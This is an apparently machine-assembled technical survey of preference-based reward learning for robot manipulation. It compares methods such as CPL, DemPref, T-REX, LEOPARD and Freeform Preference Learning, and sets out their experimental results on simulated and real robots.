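| Method | How it uses the answers | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Ignores them | 46% | 57% |
| IPL | Trains Q values | 46% | 60% |
| CPL | Trains the policy | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | Fits scores, then runs reinforcement learning | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer | Fits scores with a larger network, then runs reinforcement learning | 50% | 74% |
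| PAWS | Fits scores, then imitates weighted segments | 51–52% | 78% |

Both two-stage methods beat both fully direct ones at each budget. With 50 comparisons, CPL and IPL did no better than copying all the recordings, good and bad. When trained on the volunteers' answers about opening a door, CPL again did worse than behavioural cloning (56% against 74%), but IPL reached 76%.

The amount of data is a more likely cause of CPL's results in the table than a wrong model of the judge, since even the smaller of the 2023 datasets had 20 times as many comparisons. A wrong model is an unlikely cause because the simulated judge ranked clips by the log-probabilities that an expert policy gave to their actions, which is almost exactly how CPL scores them. The recordings also suited PAWS, because their segments tended to be good or bad throughout.

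In a further test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the advantage network once on 64-step segments and then updated the policy with segments of 64 steps or fewer. The success rate fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. The network's scores were more accurate for long segments than for the few steps within them. The drawback of scoring whole segments is that PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, so the robot will also copy a careless moment in an otherwise excellent carry.

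PAWS avoids reinforcement learning but still fits a separate scoring model. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) removes that model in another way. Its method, FB-PbRL, first learns from recordings with no rewards or labels. It learns a set of features for every state and action, and a policy that also takes as input a vector z specifying the task. Ideally, for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, some z makes the policy optimal.

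The comparisons are then needed only to select z, which usually contains a few hundred numbers. With the features fixed, selecting z is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local solution. A second phase also adjusts the features. Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks, often with substantially fewer labels. A new task is easy to specify because only z has to change. If the dynamics change, however, changing z isn't enough, because the features and the policy both encode how the old environment behaved.

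### Whether direct training avoids the ambiguity

Taranovic and colleagues write that direct methods "implicitly avoid the reward assignment problem". They do avoid having to fit a number to each step in a separate network. The ambiguity about what the person wants remains, because each of these methods contains a reward in another form:

- In IPL, the reward is Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].
- In CPL, α log π is a reward for which the learned policy is optimal.
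- In FB-PbRL, z equals the reward weights when the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, as the pretraining encourages them to be.

The same is true of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known direct method for language models. Hejna and colleagues show that it is a special case of CPL in which both clips last one step and begin in the same state. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the relation behind it. If a model maximises reward but pays a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from a reference model, then

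reward of an answer = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z,

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. Z is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to one prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two of them. The comparisons therefore leave one unknown number per prompt, much as a softmax expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL always learns the optimal policy for *some* reward, however little data it has. This guarantee is weak because, as with a softmax expert, the logarithm of the policy is a reward for which the policy is optimal, even if that policy usually drops the cup. They prove a stronger result, that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the person's true reward, assuming unlimited comparisons from someone who follows the regret model. CPL also needs the person's discount factor, which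 Hejna and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to find out.

Gaps in the data can leave even the policy undetermined. Suppose the robot can go around the laptop, pass over it or drop the cup, but the clips show only the last two. People prefer the laptop clip 80% of the time. With α = 1, these two policies fit the answers equally well:

| Policy | Around | Over the laptop | Drop | Predicted preference for the laptop clip |
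|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 80% |

Half the time the first robot goes around, while the second almost never does. To break such ties, Hejna and colleagues multiply the score of the rejected clip by a number λ below 1, which favours policies that stick to actions in the data. With λ = 0.5, the average misfit is 0.86 for the first policy and 0.71 for the second, so training selects the second. Favouring actions in the data is sensible when unfamiliar actions are dangerous, but here no clip contains the best action.

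Fitting a separate reward to the same clips would not help by itself, because the answers contain no information about going around. The remedy is to let the robot practise, then ask people about what it tries. Two-stage methods such as PEBBLE already do this. Hejna and Sadigh combined IPL with PEBBLE on a few tasks, but they tested CPL only on fixed recordings.

The assumed model of how people judge clips matters for both approaches. In the earlier example, an arm moves towards the destination in one clip and away from it in the other, and the two clips have equal summed rewards. If people judge the clips by regret, IPL or an ordinary two-stage method would infer that the steps in the first clip earn 4 more in total than those in the second, because it would fit the advantage and treat it as a reward.

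Mistaking the advantage function for the reward is harmless on the original table. Hejna and colleagues prove that the exact advantage function, used as a reward, has the same optimal policy as the true reward when both include the entropy bonus. But on a table where cups topple more often, the fitted number for putting a cup near the edge still reflects the old odds of toppling, and rerunning reinforcement learning will not correct it. A separate reward model is therefore worth the extra work for a move to a new table only if people judged what happened in the clips, including the toppled cups, rather than how good the decisions were.

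## Combining demonstrations with comparisons

A team that can get a decent demonstration and some comparisons can use both. If the arm could take any of 1,024 paths across the table, demonstrating one can convey up to 10 bits of information, while a comparison conveys at most one bit. But unlike a demonstration, a comparison can target a particular doubt, such as whether the laptop route is better than a drop.

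Demonstrations can also misrepresent what people want. Steering a robot arm from a keyboard is hard, so a recording may show the limits of the controls instead of the person's preferences. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) also cites a finding that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they themselves drive. Comparisons avoid both problems because people judge the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own.

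### Demonstrate first, then answer questions

Palan and colleagues combined the two sources in a method called DemPref, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, gave it a better rule for choosing questions. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, and updates it as follows:

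1. The person gives one or more demonstrations. The algorithm raises the probability of weights that make those demonstrations likely, treating the person as a softmax expert who chooses among whole trajectories.
2. The algorithm looks for the pair of trajectories whose comparison has the highest expected information about the weights, minus a cost for the person's time.
3. The person answers. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that those weights gave to the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
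4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no question is worth more than it costs.

Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, equally likely at first, and the inverse temperature is 0.5. The person demonstrates going around the table, then says a clip of going around is better than one of passing over the laptop.

| | Careful reward | Hasty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for around, over the laptop, drop | 10, 4, 0 | 8, 10, 0 |
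| Chance of demonstrating "around" | 95% | 27% |
| Belief after the demonstration | 78% | 22% |
| Chance of preferring "around" to "over the laptop" | 95% | 27% |
| Belief after the answer | 93% | 7% |

With so few paths available, the demonstration is no more informative than the answer to the comparison. On a real table, the demonstration would also be evidence against every reward that favours one of the thousands of other paths.

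The robot uses its belief after the demonstration to choose a question. Comparing "around" with "over the laptop" would give it an expected 0.32 bits of information. Comparing "over the laptop" with a drop would give only 0.03 bits, because the person is expected to give the same answer under both rewards. Suppose the robot asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.2 bits. It asks the first question, and if the person picks "around", it stops, because asking again would give an expected 0.15 bits. If the person picks "over the laptop" instead, the robot's belief in the careful reward falls to 19%. Another question would then give an expected 0.23 bits, so the robot continues.

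In the first step, both papers leave out the softmax denominator, although it differs between rewards. Doing so here would give a belief of 73% instead of 78% after the demonstration.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should always come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is given, but the algorithm can choose better questions after receiving one. Their proof is sound for a single question. For a series, it holds only if choosing the best next question at each step produces the best series, and they acknowledge that choosing by information gain doesn't guarantee this. In simulations of four tasks with 15 questions each, giving the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly.

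### Simulations and user studies

Palan and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in three simulated tasks. The table shows how many questions their algorithm needed to reach the same accuracy with and without a demonstration.

| Task | With one demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

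One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. Three demonstrations worked better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving, but worse for the arm. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm, and several poor ones can lead the algorithm to assign high probability to the wrong weights. A team with clumsy demonstrators can reduce this risk by assuming a lower inverse temperature for demonstrations, which makes each one count for less.

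Another remedy is to let people reject their own demonstration. In a variant called Iterated Correction, the person ranks two new trajectories together with the demonstration, and the top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question. With a poor driving demonstration, ten of these rankings were more effective than 25 ordinary comparisons. Part of the gain probably arises because each ranking contains three comparisons.

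Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot, which has a seven-joint arm, to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person used two methods: IRL with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers chose these amounts because the two methods had then worked about equally well with a simulated person. Participants judged that the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

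The IRL robot often didn't reach for the goal. In several cases it had learned to avoid the block too strongly, and one of the test layouts put the block closer to the robot than it had been in training. But people did not find DemPref easier to use. The software took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one participant found the questions hard to understand. In a later study with 12 people on the same robot, Bıyık and colleagues found that questions chosen by information gain were easier to answer than those chosen by the older rule used in the first study.

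Neither study compared questions alone with questions plus a demonstration. The real-robot evidence therefore supports adding questions to demonstrations, but the evidence for adding a demonstration to questions comes from simulation.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Sometimes all the demonstrations are poor, but people can still say which are less bad. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which used such rankings to train policies that beat the best demonstration. T-REX takes a short segment from each of two ranked demonstrations and assumes that the segment from the better demonstration is better. It fits a reward network to many such pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, then trains a policy on that reward. It doesn't need the demonstrator's actions or a model of how the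 demonstrator makes mistakes.

For example, someone steering the arm with a joystick might spill water on 30 steps in one carry, 20 in the next and 10 in the last, and rank the carries in that order from worst to best. A reward of −1 for each step with a spill explains the ranking. It also gives a carry with no spills a higher return than any of the person's carries, so a robot trained on this reward can do better than the person.

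But suppose the three carries took 20, 30 and 40 seconds. A reward for taking longer would explain the ranking equally well, and a robot trained on it would never deliver the cup. We can expect T-REX to beat its demonstrator only if the learned reward keeps rising with the true one for behaviour better than any demonstration.

Brown, Goo and colleagues tested this condition on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In five of the eight, the learned reward accurately predicted the scores of much better play. The table shows two of those five games and the three where the predictions were worse.

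| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Did the learned reward track the true score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Well |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Well |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Less well |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Less well |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Less well |

T-REX's learned reward for Pong favoured long games without a clear winner. Christiano and colleagues also got endless rallies in Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start. T-REX collects no further judgements during training, so nobody can correct such a mistake. A policy can score highly even when the learned reward is wrong. In Q*bert, the learned reward was a poor guide to the true score, but the policy found a repeatable way to score points that no demonstration contained.

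The rankings don't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the Atari demonstrations, their majority answers agreed with the true order 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. With recordings of human novices and correct rankings, it beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

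### Training on both sources at once

DemPref uses Bayesian updates, so its belief about the reward retains evidence from the demonstration as it learns from comparisons. Methods based on neural networks usually train on demonstrations first and then on comparisons, and the second stage can overwrite what the network learned in the first. Training on both throughout avoids this, but the two training signals have to be compatible.

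*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023) describes a case in which demonstrations and comparisons give incompatible signals. Comparisons need a reward that stays the same as the robot improves. Adversarial imitation, like the adversarial IRL method described earlier, uses a classifier's score as its reward, and this score depends on what the robot currently does. Once the robot copies the expert perfectly, the classifier gives every step a 50% chance of being the expert's, so its score no longer shows that one trajectory is better than another.

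The proposed method, AILP, gets its reward by adding the logarithm of the robot's own action probability to the classifier's score. Suppose the expert takes an action 80% of the time and the robot takes it 20% of the time. An ideal classifier's score is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and adding ln 0.2 = −1.61 gives −0.22. When the robot also reaches 80%, the score falls to 0, but the sum is still ln 0.8 = −0.22. This sum is the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the stand-in reward described earlier. AILP adds a penalty whenever the preferred clip has a lower total reward than the rejected one.

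LEOPARD, from Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoids the classifier by turning every kind of feedback into a ranking. Good demonstrations rank above everything the robot does, and deliberately bad ones rank below it. For each trajectory A that ranks above others, the model calculates the probability of choosing A from a set that contains A and everything below it:

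P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + Σ exp(βR(B))),

where the sum runs over the trajectories B that rank below A. For a single comparison, the sum has one term and this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the reward to make all these choices as probable as possible, then improves the policy, and repeats with the new behaviour.

Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with artificial feedback. In the table, the mixed condition uses half as many comparisons as the comparisons-only condition and half as many demonstrations as the demonstrations-only condition. The last two columns show other methods given the same mixture, each at its best setting. Higher scores are better.

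| Task | LEOPARD, comparisons only | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | LEOPARD, mixed | AILP, mixed | Demonstrations first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 | −172 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 | −684 | −1,720 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | 150 | −766 |

LEOPARD learned much better from the mixture of demonstrations and comparisons than the other methods did, although the version of AILP in this test left out its initial practice phase and its rule for choosing questions. The evidence that mixing helps is weaker. The mixture scored higher than demonstrations alone on two tasks and lower on two, and the only difference larger than its standard error was on Lunar Lander, where demonstrations alone did better.

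A simpler IRL method also scored 849 on Cliff Walking from demonstrations alone, more than LEOPARD scored with the mixture. All these demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so comparisons had little to correct, but people would rarely provide demonstrations this good. LEOPARD's worst result in the table was its failure on Cliff Walking with comparisons alone, which the mixture avoided. The mixture is therefore a reasonable choice when a team doesn't know which source will be weak.

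LEOPARD also assumes that good demonstrations are better than anything the robot will ever do. If the robot outperforms its teacher, this assumption becomes false and training will lower the reward for the robot's improvements. T-REX avoids this problem because it ranks the demonstrations only against each other.

### Using a demonstration to interpret the answers

A comparison between two clips doesn't show which steps made one better. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a demonstration to estimate this. Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), finds the most similar step in the demonstration for each step of a clip and measures the distance d between them. The weight of step t is

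wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the steps k in the clip. The number τ controls how strongly the weights favour steps close to the demonstration. For three steps at distances of 0.2, 1 and 2, the best value in the experiments, τ = 0.7, gives weights of 72%, 23% and 5%. The score of a clip is the weighted sum of its rewards, which goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual.

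Gao and colleagues tested SPW with one demonstration and 100 or 200 simulated comparisons on eight robot-arm tasks. The policies learned from existing recordings, without further practice. The table shows average success rates, including those of LiRE, the best of the methods that used only comparisons.

| Method | Evidence | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward network | Comparisons | 45% | 42% |
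| LiRE | Comparisons arranged into ranked lists | 54% | 56% |
| SPW | Comparisons and one demonstration | 62% | 69% |

The benefit was clearest in the box-closing task. The ordinary reward network, trained on 100 comparisons, succeeded in 2% of attempts, and behavioural cloning from the demonstration in 18%. SPW, which used both the comparisons and the demonstration, reached 47%. With 200 answers from real people, SPW reached 56%, compared with 19% for the Preference Transformer, which used only the answers.

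On other tasks, the demonstration added little or nothing. With 100 comparisons, the ordinary network succeeded in 98% of attempts at pulling a lever, the same as SPW. At pulling a handle sideways, LiRE beat SPW at both budgets, 61% to 50% and 65% to 59%. Success rates often varied by 10 to 15 percentage points between training runs, so small differences on single tasks are weak evidence.

Using the demonstration badly can give worse results than not using it. With 100 comparisons, learning from comparisons alone gave an average success rate of 45%. Cloning the demonstration first gave 42%, and training the reward network on it first gave 22%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reward networks trained this way overfitted the single demonstration.

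SPW's weights suit tasks where a few successful steps decide the outcome, but they are less suitable when people reject a clip because of a mistake. If the demonstration goes around the laptop, the steps in the rejected clip that pass over it are far from anything in the demonstration, so they get little weight even though they are the steps the person objects to. The network may then learn low rewards for the harmless steps at the beginning of the clip.

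### Whether mixing helps when data are unlimited

These experiments all used limited feedback, where a second source can speed up learning even if the first would eventually provide the same information. Skalse and colleagues study what combining sources adds when both are unlimited. They call two sources *incomparable* if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other can't. Their Theorem 4.1 states that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, because a reward has to fit both sets of data.

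The badly placed chair, which makes half of the attempts to go around end in a drop, gives an example. Suppose we know that getting around returns 10 and a drop returns 0, but not what passing over the laptop returns:

| Evidence | What it shows about the laptop route |
|---|---|
| Perfect comparisons of the three outcomes | Its return is between 0 and 10 |
| An optimal expert who always tries to go around | Its return is below 5 |
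| Both | Its return is between 0 and 5 |

The robot can't learn from the comparisons alone whether the gamble is worthwhile, or from the demonstrations alone whether the laptop route is better than a drop. With both, it can choose correctly whether or not the way around is blocked.

In many pairs of sources, one makes the other redundant given enough data. Skalse and colleagues caution that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities within one environment. For instance, unlimited noisy comparisons of full trajectories reveal everything about the reward that a softmax expert's demonstrations do, so the demonstrations eventually add nothing. Even together, the two sources cannot reveal the potential-shaping bonus for getting halfway around the table. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments instead, which can reduce ambiguity for the same reason that watching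 experts on different tables can.

The theorem also assumes that the model of the person is right for both sources. If it is wrong, the sources may contradict each other, which can reveal the error. The expert with slippery fingers dropped the cup more often than they passed over the laptop, so a softmax model of the demonstrations predicts that they will prefer the clip of a drop 88% of the time. If they keep choosing the laptop clip instead, the team learns that something is wrong with its model of the demonstrations. More recordings of the same expert would not have revealed this.

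## Capturing several qualities of a robot's behaviour

Most of the methods so far give each trajectory a single score. But a person watching a robot set a table may notice how fast it works, how gently it puts down the plates and whether it touches the food. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that rewards for progress ignore how the robot did the task, and that a single "better overall" label is too ambiguous to capture this. Preferences can capture qualities such as care, hygiene or comfort only if the person can judge them, the label records them and the model can represent them.

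### Where a judgement gets lost

Someone watching a video can see a spill, or the robot's fingers touching the toast, but can't feel how hard the arm presses. The simulated robot that pressed far too hard while scratching an itch might look gentle on screen. A force sensor and a written limit on pressure would work better here than any number of comparisons.

Suppose carry A takes 20 seconds and spills a little, while carry B takes 40 seconds and spills nothing. A person who answers "B is better" has probably noticed that A is faster, but the label doesn't include this. If they choose A the next day because guests are waiting, the two answers contradict each other, and a model that gives each carry one score fits both answers best when the two scores are equal.

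Separate labels for speed and dryness would be the same on both days, but they don't show whether saving 20 seconds is worth a spill. An overall label does show this, so the two kinds of label complement each other.

The Trajectory Preference Perceptron could learn only about qualities that its designers had turned into features. Neural networks don't need hand-designed features, but their inputs still limit what they can learn. For example, a network without force-sensor readings can't measure how tightly a robot grips an object.

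### How Freeform Preference Learning works

Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) changes both the label and the model:

1. A person watches two complete trajectories side by side and compares them on several *preference axes*, which are named qualities such as speed or hygiene. The person can choose the names.
2. A reward model learns to score any trajectory on any named axis.
3. The software scores all the recorded trajectories on a chosen set of axes.
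4. A policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with the scores as part of its instructions.
5. The robot tries the task with high scores in its instructions, people compare the new attempts, and the process repeats.

The reward model is a vision-language model that receives images from the trajectory and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" Since the axis is a piece of text, the model can use what it already knows about words, for instance that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing. The score of trajectory τ on axis l is

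r(τ | l) = Σ g(o₁, …, oᵢ, l),

where the sum runs over the time steps i, and g is the network's output after seeing the images o₁ to oᵢ. Because g depends on all the images so far, it can penalise a second spill more than a first.

Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each axis and adds up the misfits. Suppose the model gives carries A and B scores of 2 and 0.5 for speed, and −1 and 1 for dryness. It then predicts an 82% chance that the person will call A faster and an 88% chance that they will call B drier. If the person gives both answers, the misfits are 0.20 and 0.13, for a total of 0.33. People can also call two trajectories equal on an axis, but FPL discards those answers.

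Before training the policy, the software standardises the scores on each axis, so a score of 2 means two standard deviations better than the average recorded trajectory. During training, the instruction for one attempt at serving toast might include a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, and the policy learns what a fairly quick and very unhygienic attempt looks like. When the robot is at work, the user asks for a high hygiene score instead.

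This resembles the positive and negative labels in π∗0.6, but uses several numbers instead of one label. It also lets the policy learn from bad attempts without copying them later.

Somebody still has to choose the target scores, and it may be impossible to achieve both extreme speed and perfect dryness. A trajectory can also score well through luck. A cup set down near the edge of the table usually stays upright, so the trajectory may get a good score for placement, and a policy given a high target score for placement may then copy it.

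### What the FPL experiments found

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on four real tasks with a seven-joint Franka arm. The table shows each method's success rate over 20 trials per task. The two single-label methods train the policy the same way as FPL but use overall preferences.

| Method | Set a table | Serve toast | Fold shorts | Put a cube in the requested bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
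| Behavioural cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Cloning of demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Single labels, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Single labels, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above the next best method, which uses no preferences between trajectories. In the "more pairs" row, people gave about as many labels in total as for FPL, except on the shorts task, where this would have cost too much. More labels therefore don't explain FPL's lead on the other tasks.

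The cube task makes FPL's lead look larger because it tests whether the user can tell the policy which of three bowls to use. The other policies had no separate score for each bowl and placed the cube almost at random. Without this task, FPL averages 73% and the next best policy 40%. The shorts result is the least certain, with standard errors of about 10 points on each rate.

On the toast task, policies trained on overall labels did worse than plain cloning. Torne and colleagues explain that one attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People found it hard to say which was better overall, but did not have this difficulty when judging hygiene and damage separately.

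People made over 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of toast trajectories, about five per pair. They used 41 labels, many of them synonyms, which the researchers sorted into six topics. The policy used five axes. According to the appendix, the researchers chose the axes in advance for the other three tasks, so the toast task is the main test of letting people name their own axes.

Collecting labels this way was about 1.85 times as fast per label, because people watch the videos once and answer several questions. Each pair still takes longer, since at that rate five labels take about 2.7 times as long as one overall label.

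Torne and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards during one attempt at setting the table. FPL's scores changed when the robot placed each item, whereas the single-label reward jumped near the end, when nothing important happened. They point out that nobody had divided the task into stages. But the axes had names such as "quality of placement of cup", which already specified which events to detect.

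In simulation, the advantage of separate axes was less consistent. One task was to put bread and a can into the correct boxes, in order and without dropping them. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts and the single-label method, given the same number of labels, in 79%, with standard errors of 9 and 6 points. Methods without preferences succeeded in 4% to 17%. Another version averaged the scores from FPL's reward model across axes and used the average to weight the imitation data, and it succeeded in only 18%. On this task, giving the policy scores as instructions improved success far more than having several axes did.

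The other simulated task gave clearer evidence for separate axes. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recordings contained fast attempts only for the left-hand peg. FPL's policy combined the two qualities and finished in 253 steps on average, compared with 392 to 396 for the single-label policies. Those policies still succeeded in 89% to 95% of attempts, so FPL's advantage was mostly speed.

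None of this shows that FPL can teach a task that nobody can demonstrate. Three of the real tasks began with 100 to 148 demonstrations. No demonstrations are listed for the cube task, but its policy, like the others, started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on robot data. The main results are success rates, so they also don't show how much individual qualities such as hygiene or care improved.

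### Completing a task and following a preference

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures task success and preference satisfaction separately. Most of the benchmark's 312 simulated tasks come with a preference stated in words. A *motion* preference might be to keep away from the stove, and a *skill* preference to pick up a mug by its handle. A *user profile* might describe someone who likes to protect table surfaces, so the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

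Each attempt gets a mark d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it followed the preference. The satisfaction score is

satisfaction = (1/N) Σ cₙdₙ,

where N is the number of attempts and cₙ is 1 if attempt n completed the task and 0 if it didn't. A robot gets no credit for avoiding the stove if it never delivers the mug.

The table shows the results for π0.5 before and after it trained on demonstrations of the preferences.

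| Preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

Before this training, the policy nearly always completed the motion and skill tasks but did little to satisfy the preferences. In both rows, satisfaction is a quarter of the success rate, as it would be if every successful attempt got the lowest score above zero. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem.

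Training on demonstrations largely fixed the problem for familiar arrangements of objects, but with new arrangements, average success fell to 37.5% and satisfaction to 28.4%. After learning two preferences separately, a policy satisfied both in only 25% of attempts, so FPL's success with the pegs may not carry over to other combinations. When the preference conflicted with the task, the policy followed the task in 33% of attempts, the preference in 29%, and neither in 38%.

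Li and colleagues train the policy on generated demonstrations rather than comparisons, and they give it the preference directly. The benchmark therefore tests whether a policy can follow a known preference, not whether a method can discover one. It also includes only preferences that software can check, which mostly excludes comfort and good taste.

Comparisons may be unnecessary for qualities that software can check. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) steers policies with written formulas for qualities such as speed and smoothness. One formula divides the average squared change between successive actions by the average squared size of the actions, so a lower number means smoother motion. In the toast experiment, a clock could have replaced the 283 human judgements about speed, but the 284 about hygiene would have been much harder to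 replace.

### Folding cloth and peeling fruit

Preferences suit tasks with soft objects because people find it hard to describe a good fold or a clean peel. However, two experiments in this area that use the word "preference" collected other kinds of evidence.

In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) taught a pair of robot arms several ways to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. For each style, they recorded 60 demonstrations of the fold they wanted and used 60 of another style as examples to avoid. Their method, RKO, moves the policy towards the first set and away from the second, and gives extra weight to demonstrations that look alike but belong to different sets.

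RKO beat ordinary imitation of the chosen style on all nine combinations of garment and style, averaging 0.69 against 0.56. It was the best method on only four of the nine, and a simpler method without the extra weights averaged 0.66. Scores varied widely between the ten runs in each condition, so the ranking of the preference methods is uncertain. The score counts correct picks and places, so it measures whether the robot followed the chosen style but not how neat the result was.

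*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured quality more directly. The robot first learned to peel from 50 to 200 demonstrations. One expert then judged the recordings, giving a thickness category for every half second and a score from 0 to 9 for the whole peel. The overall score covered qualities that the thickness labels missed, such as smoothness and continuity.

A reward model learned to predict a weighted sum of the two. A small second network then learned to correct the original policy's actions by imitating the recorded steps, with more weight on those with higher rewards. The table shows success rates and average overall scores. A peel counted as a success if it scored above 3.

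| Training | Apples | Potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 60%, score 3.8 | 80%, score 5.9 |
| With thickness labels | 40%, score 3.8 | 60%, score 4.0 |
| With overall scores | 0%, score 1.4 | 60%, score 4.4 |
| With both | 100%, score 7.1 | 100%, score 7.3 |

Using both kinds of label together worked best, while using either one alone did no better than the original policy and often did worse. But each figure comes from only five trials, and even five successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 100%. The experiment is therefore only moderate evidence that both kinds of label are necessary.

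Ratings have an advantage over comparisons because they directly record how much two peels differ, as with a 7 and a 3. But the researchers had to decide how much reward to assign each rating and how to weight thickness against appearance, and they set these values separately for each type of produce. All the ratings came from one person, so the robot learned that expert's idea of a good peel. The policy also received readings from a force sensor, which helped it control contact that the cameras could not fully show.

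### General reward models for robots

Collecting new judgements for every task is expensive, so several groups have trained reward models that can score videos of many tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) warns that outputs of the same form can mean different things. A score of 0.8 might mean that a task is 80% complete, that success is likely or that people would like the behaviour. Many of these models estimate progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes this as working out what the robot has completed and how far it is from the goal.

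In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each attempt from 1 to 5 based on the final state. Most of their recordings were successful demonstrations, so they created failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot.

They then used the model's marks to train a real robot arm. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, it reached 75% and 90% on the same tasks. The marks are useful for teaching a robot to finish a task, but a robot that carried its load over the laptop without spilling would still get full marks.

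*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress estimates with comparisons between trajectories. Its model was trained on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and related sources, including videos of people. In an expert's video, the progress label is the fraction of the video that has played. This label doesn't work for failed attempts, where progress may rise and fall, so the model also learns to predict which of two trajectories better completes the task.

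The software generates these comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a success with a failure or a normal video with a partly reversed one. Liang and colleagues measured how well the model's scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. In one real-world task, a robot trained with Robometer's rewards improved from 20% to 85% success, compared with 55% using RoboReward's.

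Robometer still measures progress despite the comparisons, because no person judged how the robot moved. It can also lose information about speed. The model receives eight frames spread over each trajectory, so a carry and the same carry at half speed look almost identical. This sampling is partly meant to stop the model from using length as a sign of quality. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model also has no direct access to contact forces and no output for safety.

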